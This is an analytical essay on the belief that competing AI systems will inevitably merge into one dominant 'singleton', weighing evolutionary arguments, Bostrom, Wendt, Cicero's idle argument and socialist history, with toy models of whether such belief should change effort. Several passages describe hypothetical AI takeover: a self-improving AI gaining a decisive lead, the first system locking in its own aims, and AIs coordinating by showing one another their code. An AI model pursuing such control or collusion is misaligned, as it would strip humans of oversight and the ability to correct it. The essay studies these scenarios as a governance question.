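# Belief in Inevitable AI Unification: Fatalism, Demobilization and Urgency

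## What inevitable AI unification means, and what believing it might do

Belief in inevitable AI unification is the conviction that competing AI systems, or the companies and states that own them, must eventually merge into one dominant agent or give way to it, whatever anyone does. People reach it from evolutionary biology, the economics of scale, or the idea that an AI able to improve itself would leave every rival behind. The belief can change behaviour whether or not it is true. A legislator who takes a single ruling AI for granted might drop a bill against concentrated power as a waste of time, rewrite it to bind the eventual ruler, vote public money for a national project to become that ruler, or push the original bill harder than before. Researchers can gather evidence on which of these believers actually do without first settling whether unification is inevitable.

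### The evolutionary argument

The simplest form of the argument for inevitable AI unification starts from biology, where smaller units have repeatedly merged into larger ones, as when genes joined into chromosomes, single cells into animals, and solitary insects into colonies. The argument holds that merged units outcompete separate ones, and that because AI systems compete with one another, they will eventually become a single system.

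Biologists call such mergers major evolutionary transitions, in which formerly independent units become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole. The standard example is the eukaryotic cell, the kind that makes up every animal and plant. Two ancient microbes joined, and their descendants became the nucleus and the mitochondria, which supply energy, of a single cell that divides as one. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas sets out the three marks of a transition that the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry proposed. The small units lose the ability to copy themselves separately, they divide the work among themselves, and the whole develops a new way of storing and passing on information. Agüera y Arcas counts AI as the latest transition, a partnership of people and machines.

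In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper from the Center for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi describes how competition spread farming through human societies. Farming produced more food from a given piece of land than foraging did, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than foragers, and most people would probably not have chosen the change, but after some thousands of years nearly everyone farmed.

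Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) fairly states the AI version of the argument, though it opposes the conclusion. On this account, an AI that can rewrite itself and enlarge its own hardware would turn each gain into further gains. Power imbalances reinforce themselves, so at a high enough level of technology one power dominates everything. Unification could also come by agreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk whom Assadi quotes, thinks that a group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single one. Futurist writers often suppose that such agents would show one another their code to prove that they will keep their bargains.

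The argument is weakest where it moves from larger units to a single one. Every biological transition produced a great many new individuals, which went on competing with each other. As Assadi observes, no state has ever ruled the whole world, and no organism has contained all of life, at least since life began. Older forms also survived. Antikythera's chapter notes that eukaryotes did not replace bacteria, and social insects did not replace solitary ones. So the biology supports only a rise in the size of the largest units. To conclude that there will be a single survivor, the argument must also assume that one competitor gains a lead the others cannot close, or that they all keep a bargain. Assadi doubts that anyone can be confident of either, because several countries might speed up at about the same time, and the code of very large neural networks may be as opaque to the networks themselves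 as our brains are to us.

It is also unsettled whether natural selection is the right model for AI. Szathmáry co-wrote a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI", meaning AI systems that can themselves undergo evolution. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the paper compares some current trends, such as teams of AI agents that blur what counts as one AI, to the major transitions. The article concludes that these trends are not yet evidence of a transition, because the same things happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Friederich add in *The Selfish Machine* that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian. They argue that developers who choose which models to copy are more like cattle breeders than like nature, and that breeders keep a good deal of control.

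Palladium's essay goes further and claims that no single ruler could last. It argues that a power without outside enemies has nothing to hold its parts together, so its agencies and factions turn on each other. The essay supports this with political history and theorems about the limits of self-reference in logic. The history is the stronger evidence, but it concerns human institutions, and the other side disputes that it applies to software.

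### One ruler, or one organism

AI unification is the outcome in which one AI system, or one actor using AI, holds decisive control at the highest level. *What Is a Singleton?* (2006) explains a broader term introduced by its author, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A superintelligent machine that nothing else could thwart would be a singleton. So would a democratic world republic, which need not involve AI. A singleton may also contain many independent people pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which several independent AI systems or AI-using powers persist and none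 controls the rest. Today's system of states would be multipolar in this sense if several governments each ran an advanced AI and none could give orders to the others.

Writers who invoke biology often mean a merging of humans with AI. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg propose in a 2025 *PNAS* opinion article, excerpted in MindBlog's *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), that humans and AI, as they grow more dependent on each other, could come to function as one individual on which selection acts as a whole. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a summary from Rainey's institute, the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists what they see as early signs: AI systems already influence whom people meet, which jobs they get and what schooling they can reach; people train AI, which then shapes people; and doing without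 AI may become steadily harder. In the future they imagine, humans would supply reproduction and energy while AI served as the informational hub.

That is a merger of people with AI, and it does not require that there be only one such individual. Rainey's later article, *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), distinguishes three routes. Powerful AI systems might coordinate human affairs and persist without reproducing, AI lineages that copy themselves might enter partnerships with humans, or parents might hand AI systems down to their children under some stable social rule. The first route looks most like a singleton, but Rainey places it largely outside true evolutionary individuality. The other two lead to populations of human–AI composites that vary, reproduce and compete. One of his illustrations is a firm whose routines and accumulated knowledge sit in a portable AI. Copying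 the AI to a new site and recruiting new staff there produces a daughter firm that resembles its parent.

In every known transition, the parts lost autonomy, and Rainey warns that the partner that started the process is not guaranteed to end up in control. Humans could become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria did. People worried about human control have reason to care about this possibility even if no single AI ever rules.

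### Four strengths of the claim

"AI will end as one" can mean that unification is certain, certain unless somebody stops it, likely, or possible. These meanings are easy to confuse because a long historical trend can be used to illustrate any of them.

Only the unconditional version, that the outcome will come about whatever anyone does, is strictly an inevitability belief. Fatalists infer from it that effort is pointless, an inference the weaker versions don't support. Named authors who hold the unconditional version about AI are hard to find. The political scientist Alexander Wendt has argued that a world state is inevitable, but AI plays no part in his case. The writer Brian Christian raised the idea only as a question, in *Is the unipolar future of a "singleton" the inevitable destiny of intelligent life?* Despite its title, *Why humans and AI must co-evolve into a single organism* makes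 a conditional claim: if biological humans are to remain meaningful agents, a hybrid of humans and AI is the only arrangement likely to stay stable. The "must" refers to what a good outcome requires, and the paper also describes four bad outcomes.

Assadi comes nearest to "certain unless stopped", though about a different outcome. His subject is what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He names three things that could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that a community can ignore its competitors. If one grants that drift is unavoidable when all three are missing, a lower bound on its probability follows:

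P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Suppose, for illustration, that someone puts these at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The product is 0.21, so that person should think an unchosen future at least 21 per cent likely, before adjusting for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first. This is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to prevent the drift. Assadi aims to show how confident one must be about at least one safeguard to dismiss the danger, and he recommends no numbers of his own.

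Assadi treats continued competition as inevitable, which makes him an awkward source for the claim that unification is. He lists unification among the remedies. He thinks a world government is only possible, and he warns that working towards one raises the risk of global tyranny.

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually unify into a singleton, and he considers this "more likely true than not". His main evidence is the trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He adds that new technologies such as surveillance and AI could help bring this about, and that one agency might gain a decisive lead through a breakthrough. But he also notes that wider use of cryptography may make centralised control harder, and that "enlightened resistance" may succeed if a singleton's disadvantages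 outweigh its benefits. A fatalistic reading of Bostrom ignores these qualifications.

Rainey and Hochberg claim only that unification is possible. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) described pairings of humans and AI as easy to envisage, since they would require little more than a practice of copying algorithms from parents' devices to their children's, but this is weaker than a forecast. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's summary of the 2025 article, the outcome depends less on the technology than on how societies, governments and institutions shape the relationship. A reader who accepted this would have more reason to take part in shaping it.

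### AI's arrival is a separate claim

Far more people say that AI is inevitable than say that AI will unify. The more common claim is that AI will arrive and spread into work, schools and government no matter who objects. That could happen in a multipolar world, and a singleton (a single authority with final control over the world) could exist without any AI in charge. Most of the available evidence, including the studies of AI resignation (the sense that AI's course is fixed and one has no power over it), concerns the more common claim.

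Findings about belief in AI's inevitable arrival may not carry over to belief in inevitable unification. Someone resigned to AI at the office can still switch suppliers, back a rival company or hope that another country will regulate better, but these options depend on there being competing companies and countries. Bostrom makes a similar point about states: when one goes wrong, others may overtake it, intervene, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform, and none of these remedies would be available under a bad singleton. He also thinks a singleton might prove perpetually stable. Belief in unification could therefore discourage people more than belief in AI's arrival does, because it leaves them fewer alternatives. Or it could alarm them more, because the loss would be permanent. Both are guesses, and the two beliefs need to be measured separately.

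### Four ways to respond

A person who comes to believe in unification can respond in at least four ways. The table gives one act for each response and the kind of observation that would identify it.

| Response | A concrete act | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | A volunteer cancels her monthly gift to a group that lobbies for AI regulation and stops attending its meetings | Her money and hours fall across all related causes after she takes up the belief, and fall further than those of similar people who did not |
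| Redirection | A competition lawyer stops challenging AI mergers and starts drafting rules on who may dismiss the directors of a dominant AI developer | Total effort holds roughly steady while its aim moves from preventing a single winner to setting the winner's terms |
| Race response | A government shortens safety testing to keep its national AI programme ahead of a rival's | Money and staff move to a favoured contender, or safeguards loosen, and records from the time give the expectation of a sole winner as the reason |
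| Stronger resistance | A donor doubles her gifts to a campaign for an international limit on the size of AI systems | Costly effort at prevention rises after she takes up the belief, and exceeds that of people who think unification merely possible |

Bostrom's short note contains a motive for three of the four responses, all except withdrawal. If a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, which is a reason to work on its constitution early. He suggests that a singleton created in advance might share benefits more fairly than one imposed by a victorious state or elite. An agency with a decisive lead could stop others from catching up, and anyone who expects that has a reason to want the lead. He also says that resistance might work.

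There are already second-hand accounts of the race response. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), an essay that contrasts a single dominant AI with a stable world of many, the stated strategies of the leading Western laboratories largely follow the single-AI plan. Palladium attributes an older, more protective version to Yudkowsky, who proposed building a friendly self-improving AI that would take over before anyone's unfriendly one could. Both accounts come from commentators who take a side in the debate, and neither establishes that belief in a sole winner caused the strategy, since a company with investors has ordinary commercial reasons to want to be first.

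In every row of the table, people's motives may explain why they hold the belief. People who are already tired of campaigning may adopt it because it excuses them, and people who stand to profit from a race may adopt it because it makes the race look good. If data from a single point in time show that believers are less active than others, we can't tell whether the belief made them so. Withdrawal is also easy to confuse with redirection. An organisation that loses the competition lawyer sees only that she left, although her effort now goes elsewhere. Demobilization, meaning a fall in the effort people give to a cause at some sacrifice to themselves, therefore has to be measured across causes and in money, hours or votes, because people can say in a survey that they care without giving up anything.

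The effect of the belief also depends on its strength. People may call unification "inevitable" whether they think nothing can prevent it or think it is certain only if no one stops it. The second group has far more reason to resist harder. A study that used only the word "inevitable" could therefore find that what looks like the same belief increases effort in some people and reduces it in others.

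Researchers could test the effects of this belief directly by randomly assigning people to read that a single ruling AI is certain, certain unless stopped, likely or an open question. They could then offer each person real money to keep or give to a campaign, and check some months later who had joined one, changed jobs or written to a representative. Bostrom and Assadi cite no study of this kind, and their case rests on argument and long-run history rather than measurements of believers. Because evidence about the belief itself is thin, any assessment has to rely heavily on comparable cases, such as political movements convinced that history guaranteed their victory, people who expected nuclear war or thought it too late to stop climate change, and voters told that an election was settled.

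None of these is a close match. A revolutionary who believes victory is certain wants it, while some people who expect a single ruling AI dread it and others hope to own it. Climate damage comes in degrees, so someone who thinks it is too late to prevent warming can still work to limit it. Unification seems more all-or-nothing, but Bostrom's definition of a singleton leaves open who governs it and how, so it too could turn out in different ways.

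## Whether inevitability makes effort pointless

A volunteer might cancel her donation to an AI-regulation campaign because she now thinks a single ruling AI is certain and concludes that her money can't matter. We can check whether her conclusion follows from the forecast without knowing whether the forecast is right. Greek philosophers examined the same kind of reasoning more than two thousand years ago, using a sick man as their example.

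### The idle argument

The argument survives in Cicero's *de Fato* (*On Fate*), a dialogue that the Roman statesman set in 44 BC, shortly after Julius Caesar's death. Philosophers called it the idle argument, because anyone who followed it would do nothing for the rest of their life. It runs as follows:

1. If you are fated to recover from your illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
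2. If you are fated not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. You are fated either to recover or not to recover.
4. So there is no point in calling a doctor.

The conclusion follows. If the first two statements are true, the doctor makes no difference in either case, and the third rules out any other case. Any fault in the argument must lie in the first two.

Cicero points out that the argument doesn't need fate. The same conclusion follows from "it has always been true that you will recover" as from "you are fated to recover". This version is closer to what people say about AI, since few who call an outcome inevitable believe in fate. They reason that one AI will either end up in control or it won't, and that if it will, a law against it is pointless. By the same reasoning, a company that hopes to own that AI could stop working on it, because it will either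 win or lose, but no company does this.

Cicero separates the truth of a prediction from the causes of the event. Suppose somebody had said centuries in advance that the general Scipio would take the city of Numantia. The prediction would have been true all along, but the city still fell because Scipio's army captured it. A person deciding whether to act needs to know what would happen under each choice. They can't learn that from a true prediction, which describes only what will happen given everything people are going to do.

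The best-known reply comes from Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC. He believed that everything happens by fate, so he could not answer the idle argument by denying its third statement. According to Cicero, he distinguished two kinds of fated event. "Socrates will die on this day" is simple, because the day is fixed whatever Socrates does. "Laius will father Oedipus" cannot be true whether or not Laius sleeps with a woman, so that act must be fated too. Chrysippus called such events "confatal", meaning fated together. Recovery from an illness is usually of this kind. A patient may be fated to recover by calling the doctor, in which case the first statement of the idle argument is false, because he would not recover without calling.

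### What the reply rescues and what it leaves

Chrysippus's distinction shows why the mere claim that something will happen doesn't make effort pointless. If a single AI does one day rule, it will have come to power through particular acts, such as mergers that regulators allowed, data centres that investors paid for, and treaties that governments signed or failed to sign. The claim that it will happen doesn't imply that it would have happened without those acts.

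In the strict sense, believing that unification is inevitable means believing that it will come whatever anyone does. Chrysippus conceded the same about the day of Socrates's death, which nothing Socrates did would change. If the strict belief is true, working to prevent unification is pointless, and a believer who gives up on prevention makes no logical mistake. But it would be a mistake to give up on everything else as well, just as a man who knows the day of his death can still pay his debts and make a will.

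The question then is whether AI unification is simple or confatal. An outcome that depends on thousands of decisions by companies, legislators and armies looks much more like the birth of Oedipus than like a fixed date. To show that it is simple, a believer would have to argue that the decisions cancel out, so that if one developer stops, another takes its place, and if one country passes a limit, the work moves abroad and reaches the same end. This claim about how replaceable people are can be partly true. One company's restraint might change nothing while a treaty among all the major powers changes a great deal. People easily move from "nothing I do alone will stop it" to "nothing we do together will stop it," which is a separate claim.

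Some critics think Chrysippus did not address the harder problem. Classical Wisdom's *Fate and Free Will* quotes the scholar Keith Seddon, who objects that if fate determined the patient's recovery, it also determined the call to the doctor, so it is hard to see how the patient chose freely. Carneades, a later philosopher of Plato's Academy, made a similar argument against the Stoics: if every event follows from earlier causes, nothing is in our power, but some things are in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had answered an older version of this objection by comparing the mind to a cylinder. Someone has to push a cylinder to start it moving, but it rolls because of its shape. In the same way, outside events prompt our decisions, but our own character determines how we respond. *Alexander of Aphrodisias' Lazy Arguments against Stoic Determinism* (2022) concedes that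 many of the objections raised by Alexander, an ancient follower of Aristotle, missed their target, but defends one version of the idle argument as a real difficulty for the Stoics.

This debate is about freedom, and a campaigner can mostly ignore it. She wants to know whether a new law would make a difference. If it would, it does so even if earlier causes fully determined her decision to campaign for it. Giving up can also have effects. If unification can result from what people do, it can also result from what they stop doing, and in that case her withdrawal is one of its causes.

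### Two things effort could change

The belief affects two kinds of work differently. One is prevention, which tries to keep the world multipolar. The other is shaping, which tries to make sure that if a singleton comes, people can hold it to account. A small model with invented numbers makes the difference visible. Let a multipolar world be worth 100, a singleton that answers to the people it governs 70, and an unaccountable one 0. Let *s* be the chance of a singleton and *a* the chance that it would be accountable if it came. The expected value of the future is then:

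value = (1 − *s*) × 100 + *s* × *a* × 70

If *s* is 0.6 and *a* is 0.3, the multipolar outcome contributes 0.4 × 100 = 40 and the accountable singleton contributes 0.6 × 0.3 × 70 = 12.6, for a total of 52.6. Suppose a year of work by some organisation could move either chance by 0.02.

If the organisation spends the year on prevention, *s* falls from 0.6 to 0.58. A singleton is worth 21 on average (0.3 × 70) and an outcome without one is worth 100, so the gain is 0.02 × (100 − 21) = 1.58. If it spends the year on shaping, *a* rises from 0.3 to 0.32. This matters only if a singleton comes, which has a probability of 0.6, so the gain is 0.6 × 0.02 × 70 = 0.84. On these numbers the organisation should work on prevention.

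If unification is certain, *s* is 1 and no work can reduce it, so prevention gains nothing. Shaping now matters in every case, so the same 0.02 gains 1.4. The expected value of the future falls from 52.6 to 21, but the value of the best available year of work falls by only about a ninth, from 1.58 to 1.4. Certainty is therefore a reason to switch from prevention to shaping, but almost no reason to stop working.

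Believing that unification is very likely has a different effect from believing that it is certain. In this model, the gain from prevention depends on how far the work can lower *s*, the chance of a singleton, and not on where *s* starts. If a year's work could cut *s* from 0.95 to 0.93, the gain would again be 1.58, against 1.33 for shaping. In practice a highly probable outcome may also be harder to shift, and shaping gains more once a year's work cuts *s* by less than about 0.017. A 95 per cent chance of unification is therefore not a sufficient argument for abandoning prevention unless the believer can also show that the work would barely lower that chance.

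With different numbers, certainty would make effort pointless. If all singletons were equally bad, the 70 would become 0, and shaping would gain nothing either. Shaping would also gain nothing if nobody could affect whether a singleton was accountable, perhaps because the first system to gain control would lock in whatever aims it had. So a fatalist about AI must believe both that unification is unavoidable and that nobody can influence its character. People often assume the second belief while arguing only for the first.

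### The cost of being wrong about certainty

Nobody knows that unification is certain, so the choice has to allow for being wrong about it. The table uses the same invented numbers to show the gain from a year's work if the chance of a singleton is 0.6 and can be changed, and if it is fixed at 1.

| What the organisation does | If the chance is 0.6 and can be cut | If unification is certain |
|---|---|---|
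| Works on prevention | 1.58 | 0 |
| Works on shaping | 0.84 | 1.4 |
| Withdraws | 0 | 0 |

Someone who wrongly believes unification is certain and switches to shaping it gets 0.84 instead of 1.58, a loss of 0.74. Someone who wrongly rejects that certainty and stays with prevention gets nothing instead of 1.4. Withdrawal is the worst choice in the first column and ties for worst in the second. It can be justified only if the money or time would do more good on an unrelated cause.

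In this model, redirecting effort from prevention to shaping can be reasonable even for a person who is far from sure that unification is fixed. The two kinds of work are equally valuable when she thinks the probability that it is fixed is about 35 per cent, and above that shaping is better. This threshold depends heavily on how tolerable an accountable singleton would be. If its value fell from 70 to 30, she should stay with prevention until she was about 71 per cent sure. The threshold also assumes that a year's work changes each probability by the same amount. If a year of shaping could raise the probability of accountability by 0.04, its expected gain would be 1.68, and it would be the better choice even with the probability of a singleton at 0.6.

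A mistaken belief that unification is certain does the most harm when it encourages racing. Suppose a government speeds up its AI programme because it thinks it would run a singleton more accountably than its rivals would. Suppose it is right, and racing raises the chance that a singleton, if one forms, is accountable by 0.02, but also raises the chance that one forms at all from 0.6 to 0.62. The race then lowers the expected value of the outcome by about 0.71. If a singleton were certain anyway, racing could not make one more likely, and the expected value would rise by 1.4. A government that wrongly believes unification is certain therefore ignores the main danger of racing and can come to see a policy it would otherwise reject by its own values as responsible, which does more damage than a volunteer giving up.

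### When the belief makes itself true

In the model, effort raises or lowers the chance of a singleton, but forecasts of that chance don't affect it. In practice, people decide whether to join an effort partly by guessing whether it will succeed, so a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A prediction that comes true because people believe it is called a self-fulfilling prophecy.

Suppose that stopping unification takes at least 40 people out of a group of 100, and that each person will join only if they expect a high enough chance of success. The first needs a chance of at least 1 per cent, the second 2 per cent, and so on up to the hundredth, who joins only if success is certain. If everyone expects a 50 per cent chance, 50 people join and they succeed. If everyone expects 20 per cent, 20 join and they fail. The people, the task and the obstacles are the same in both cases, so the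 outcomes differ only because the expectations do.

Alexander Wendt, whose argument for a world state is discussed below, describes a model by Thomas Schelling that works in a similar way. A few families leave an all-white neighbourhood when the first black family moves in, a few more leave when the second does, and so on. Almost none of the white families objected beforehand to a mixed neighbourhood, but each departure prompts the next until all of them have left. An outcome that hardly anyone wanted can look from outside as if an irresistible force had caused it.

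In the group of 100, neither of the moderate forecasts is accurate. Those who expected a 50 per cent chance of success were certain to succeed, and those who expected 20 per cent were certain to fail. Only the two extreme forecasts match their own results. If everyone expects no chance, nobody joins and the effort fails; if everyone expects certain success, everybody joins and it succeeds. Both the fatalist and the optimist can therefore cite the result as proof that they were right. A failed campaign doesn't show that its failure was inevitable, because a campaign that nobody joined would have failed whether or not success was possible.

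Suppose an effort to prevent unification works only if 40 out of 100 people join. If 20 have joined, one more volunteer makes no difference, because 21 is still too few. But raising everyone's expectation of turnout from 35 to 45 per cent can decide the outcome, because people then expect enough others to join for the effort to work. Anyone with a large audience who announces that unification can't be stopped therefore affects the outcome, even if they only mean to describe it. They can avoid this without hiding bad news by saying how many people are needed. "This works if 40 people join" is true at any level of turnout, and it gives each listener the number they need to decide whether to join.

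The example is built to make the effect large. If the task needed 100 people or more, no realistic expectation would be enough, and pessimism would be accurate. Real people also join campaigns out of duty, anger or loyalty, whatever the odds. Some stay home when victory seems safe because they think others will do the work, so turnout might rise with expected success up to a point and then fall. The example shows that a false belief in certainty could make itself true, but only observation can settle how often this happens and how strongly expectations affect people's willingness to make sacrifices.

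### Wendt's world state and Shannon's objection

International relations scholars have had a similar argument about whether a world state is inevitable. In *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003), Wendt argues that the world is heading for a single state with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence. He guessed that it would arrive within a hundred years, but says the theory doesn't depend on the date.

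The theory has two moving parts. People and groups want recognition, by which Wendt means that others accept them as independent subjects with rights, and they will fight to get it. Meanwhile anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, pushes governments to develop better weapons than their rivals, so that war becomes steadily more destructive. Together these drive the world through five stages:

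1. States recognise no one and may conquer each other.
2. They accept one another's right to exist but still fight limited wars.
3. They settle disputes peacefully but have no duty to help a victim of attack.
4. They defend one another, but voluntarily, and each could change its mind.
5. They hand the authority over violence to a common power that can enforce everyone's recognition.

Wendt argues that every stage before the last leaves some people exposed to being killed without redress, so people keep struggling and the stage eventually breaks down. He calls the move from the fourth stage to the fifth the most difficult step, because a working system of mutual defence seems to give everyone most of what they want.

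Like the evolutionary argument for AI unification, this one draws on biology, but its model is the growth of a single organism. A kitten doesn't aim at becoming a cat, but a normal kitten will become one unless disease or death intervenes. Wendt's "inevitable" allows for similar exceptions, so it is weaker than it sounds. He accepts that there may be long blockages and backward steps, and that a finished world state might temporarily fall apart after an outside shock. He means that a world state is the system's only stable arrangement, not that every sequence of human acts leads there on schedule.

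Wendt insists that human agency matters on every path to a world state. People choose among the many possible routes, and governments remain responsible for how people live in the meantime. He also advises a state that expects a world state to help build it, so that it can "get the best deal" possible in the new constitution. In the terms used above, he recommends shaping instead of prevention. But he calls belief in inevitability a "double-edged sword". It might lead governments to redefine their interests and so speed up the process, or persuade fanatics to force history along and make war on those who resist. He names Nazism and Bolshevism as movements built on this kind of faith.

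In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, the political scientist Vaughn Shannon (2005) disputes Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable. Wendt helped found constructivism, a school of thought which holds that the identities and interests of states come from shared ideas and practices. People can change these, so history may go forward or backward. Shannon argues that, on this view, a world state is possible but by no means inevitable, and that Wendt needs people's choices to drive his process yet lets the structure settle the result. Shannon also thinks that calling a world state inevitable does practical harm, because debate about whether one must come crowds out debate about what conditions would make one possible.

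Wendt replied to Shannon in the same issue of the journal. According to the joint summary of their exchange, Shannon charged that explaining history by its end point "conceptually denies" agency and undermines it in practice. Wendt answered that thinking this way makes people aware of how their daily acts do or don't contribute to the eventual outcome, gives them hope that a world state will one day exist, and leads them to believe that whole peoples, like individuals, can decide their own fate.

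Wendt is right on the logic. He writes that a world state will emerge "whether or not actors intend to bring it about", which is easy to misread as "whatever actors do". People can produce a result without intending it, as Schelling's white families did, and the result still depends on their acts. Wendt's world state comes about through people demanding recognition, governments building weapons and voters refusing to die in wars. Chrysippus would call it confatal, meaning fated together with the acts that produce it. The theory is therefore compatible with agency, and someone who accepted it would have no reason to conclude that effort is pointless.

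Shannon is right to object to the claim that the outcome is inevitable. Wendt himself raises the difficulty of knowing the end of a process from "inside history". His main evidence is an estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC and has fewer than 200 today, along with the histories of existing states and the possibility of computer simulation. He allows that none of this may be decisive. His theory is also very hard to refute, because it sets no deadline and permits any number of backward steps. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* raises a related objection to theories of this type, including Wendt's. It argues that political institutions depend on the particular path that led to them, so it is a mistake to explain them by a fixed destination.

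Wendt later moved some way towards Shannon. In a talk published as *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015), he still called a world state inevitable, but he now thought the moral case for it was an essential part of the explanation. The great powers have the most to lose by joining, and he conceded that nobody can force the United States to do so. He expects Americans to join in the end because refusing would contradict their own liberal and democratic principles. That may be a good prediction, but Americans could still refuse, so a world state that depends on people accepting a moral argument is likely at best, not inevitable.

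Wendt's reasons don't apply well to AI. He thinks a despotic world state would break down because the people it refused to recognise would keep struggling, and keeping order by coercion takes a lot of effort. An AI that made surveillance and force easy could remove much of that effort, and Bostrom thinks a singleton might be permanently stable. Wendt also expects a world state to grow gradually and by consent, much as the European Union did, whereas in one common scenario for AI unification a single developer suddenly pulls ahead. If an unaccountable AI-led order could last, shaping it early matters more than it does in Wendt's theory, where a bad start is eventually corrected.

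Whether talk of inevitability undermines agency in practice, as Shannon claims, is a separate, empirical question. He expects such talk to turn people away from working on the conditions for change. Wendt expects it to make them bargain for better terms or, at worst, try to force the result. Both could be right about different readers, depending on whether they take "inevitable" to mean that a world state will come about through what people do or regardless of what they do.

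## Political movements that believed unification or victory was certain

Neither Shannon nor Wendt measured how claims of inevitability affect people, but there are historical cases. Before the First World War, the theorists of Europe's socialist parties taught that capitalism was bound to fall, and their parties were still active. Germany's Social Democrats, the largest, had about a million members by 1914 and won roughly a third of the vote in the 1912 national election. Many members joined for better wages or for company, and some probably never read any theory, so the figures are evidence only that a party could teach inevitability and still grow. In their writings, the theorists explained why people should work for a victory that was already certain.

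### Plekhanov's arithmetic

The German legal philosopher Rudolf Stammler objected that if socialism is as certain as the next lunar eclipse, a party to bring it about seems as absurd as a party to bring about the eclipse.

The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov, in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), called the comparison nonsense, because no human act is among the causes of an eclipse. Socialism, if it came, would consist of human acts. Chrysippus had drawn the same distinction between simple and confatal events, and Plekhanov turned it into a sum:

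1. An event A will happen once a set of circumstances, S, is complete. A forecaster says that S will be complete by time T.
2. The forecast counted the work of the man who hears it. Call that work *a*.
3. If he says "Good!" and goes to sleep until the happy day, the total is no longer S but S − *a*.
4. Somebody else may step in with work *b*. If *b* equals *a*, the event still arrives on time.
5. If nobody steps in, it arrives later, or less fully, or not at all.

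Plekhanov added that a careful forecaster would also take into account the encouragement people draw from believing that history is on their side. Someone who stops working because victory is forecast therefore overlooks that the forecast included his own work.

Plekhanov's arithmetic is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. He assumed a "skilful and capable worker" whom nobody replaces. For one dues-paying member among a million, *a* is tiny, and S − *a* is almost exactly S. The argument therefore gives leaders a reason to keep going but gives the rank and file very little. Any large collective effort ordinarily has this problem, and believing in inevitability neither causes nor removes it.

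Plekhanov thought that fatalism had at times been a psychologically necessary basis for energetic action, and he pointed to the English Puritans, the early Muslim conquerors and Oliver Cromwell, who regarded his victories as the will of God. He argued that a person who sees his own acts as part of an inevitable course of events hesitates less, because he feels that he can't do otherwise. His examples are hand-picked, and he was unsure of one of them. The chemist and preacher Joseph Priestley had cited the vigour of the Christian Necessarians, a sect that denied free will and to which Priestley belonged. Plekhanov admitted that he did not know whether its members were really so active.

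All this concerns people who want the outcome, but most people who worry about a single ruling AI don't want one. Plekhanov treated opponents separately. He thought a strong man who resists something may well slacken once he comes to think it inevitable. But opponents are usually convinced only when the forces against them are already large, so their slackening is partly an effect of those forces, and it then adds to them. In other opponents, the same conviction produces what he called "the vigour of despair". He said Russian history offered plenty of examples but named none. He gave no way to predict which opponents would give up and which would fight harder, though a campaigner against concentrated AI power would most want to know that.

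Shaw (1988), in *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history*, judged Plekhanov's treatment of free will unsatisfactory and the issue largely irrelevant to Marxism. Shaw's criticism doesn't affect the arithmetic, which assumes only that people's actions are among the causes of the result.

### Kautsky's patient party

Karl Kautsky, the leading theorist of the German party, drew a more cautious lesson from the same certainty. In an 1893 article, which he reprinted at length in *The Road to Power* (1909), he called the Social Democrats "a revolutionary party, but not a revolution-making party". He argued that they could not create the revolution and their opponents could not prevent it, so it was not the party's job to instigate one or prepare the way for it. He expected the workers to keep growing in numbers and strength until they won. Meanwhile the party should organise, strike, publish,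 contest elections, and avoid giving the government an excuse to crush it.

Kautsky also thought that certainty kept people calm, because the opponent who feels stronger keeps his head. He believed the workers could see from the past generation that they were winning, so they would not be drawn into rash action. But the ruling class felt itself weakening every day, and he feared that it might attack in desperation and accept any amount of damage for a chance of victory. He had noticed a danger that people who predict a sole winner often overlook, which is that the expected losers also hear the prediction and may decide to attack while they still can.

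Inevitability was only one of his reasons for patience. Another was that modern armies had far better weapons than civilians, which made an armed uprising nearly hopeless. He also blamed the labour movement's worst recent setbacks on anarchist violence or similar tactics, including the Chicago bombing of 1886 and the attempts on the German emperor's life that helped Bismarck pass his anti-socialist laws. A socialist who thought victory only likely could have recommended patience for the last two reasons.

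Kautsky warned that if the party looked too moderate, the indifferent would become more indifferent and the energetic would leave, and he called revolutionary enthusiasm the greatest force behind its success. Later critics on the revolutionary left still thought his theory had disarmed the party. Marxist Left Review's *Kautsky*, an article in a partisan journal, quotes Marek Waldenberg's judgement that neither Kautsky nor August Bebel, the party's leader, had a clear idea of what the party should do during a revolutionary struggle for power. Mutinous sailors, rather than the party, started the German revolution in November 1918. Kautsky's defenders could reply that he had always said no party could make a revolution.

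The belief that victory was certain didn't obviously reduce the German socialists' total effort, but it gave them a reason to put that effort into building up the party and to leave the decisive moment unplanned. If that moment never comes, or comes in a different form, a movement that has worked this way may be very large but not know what to do.

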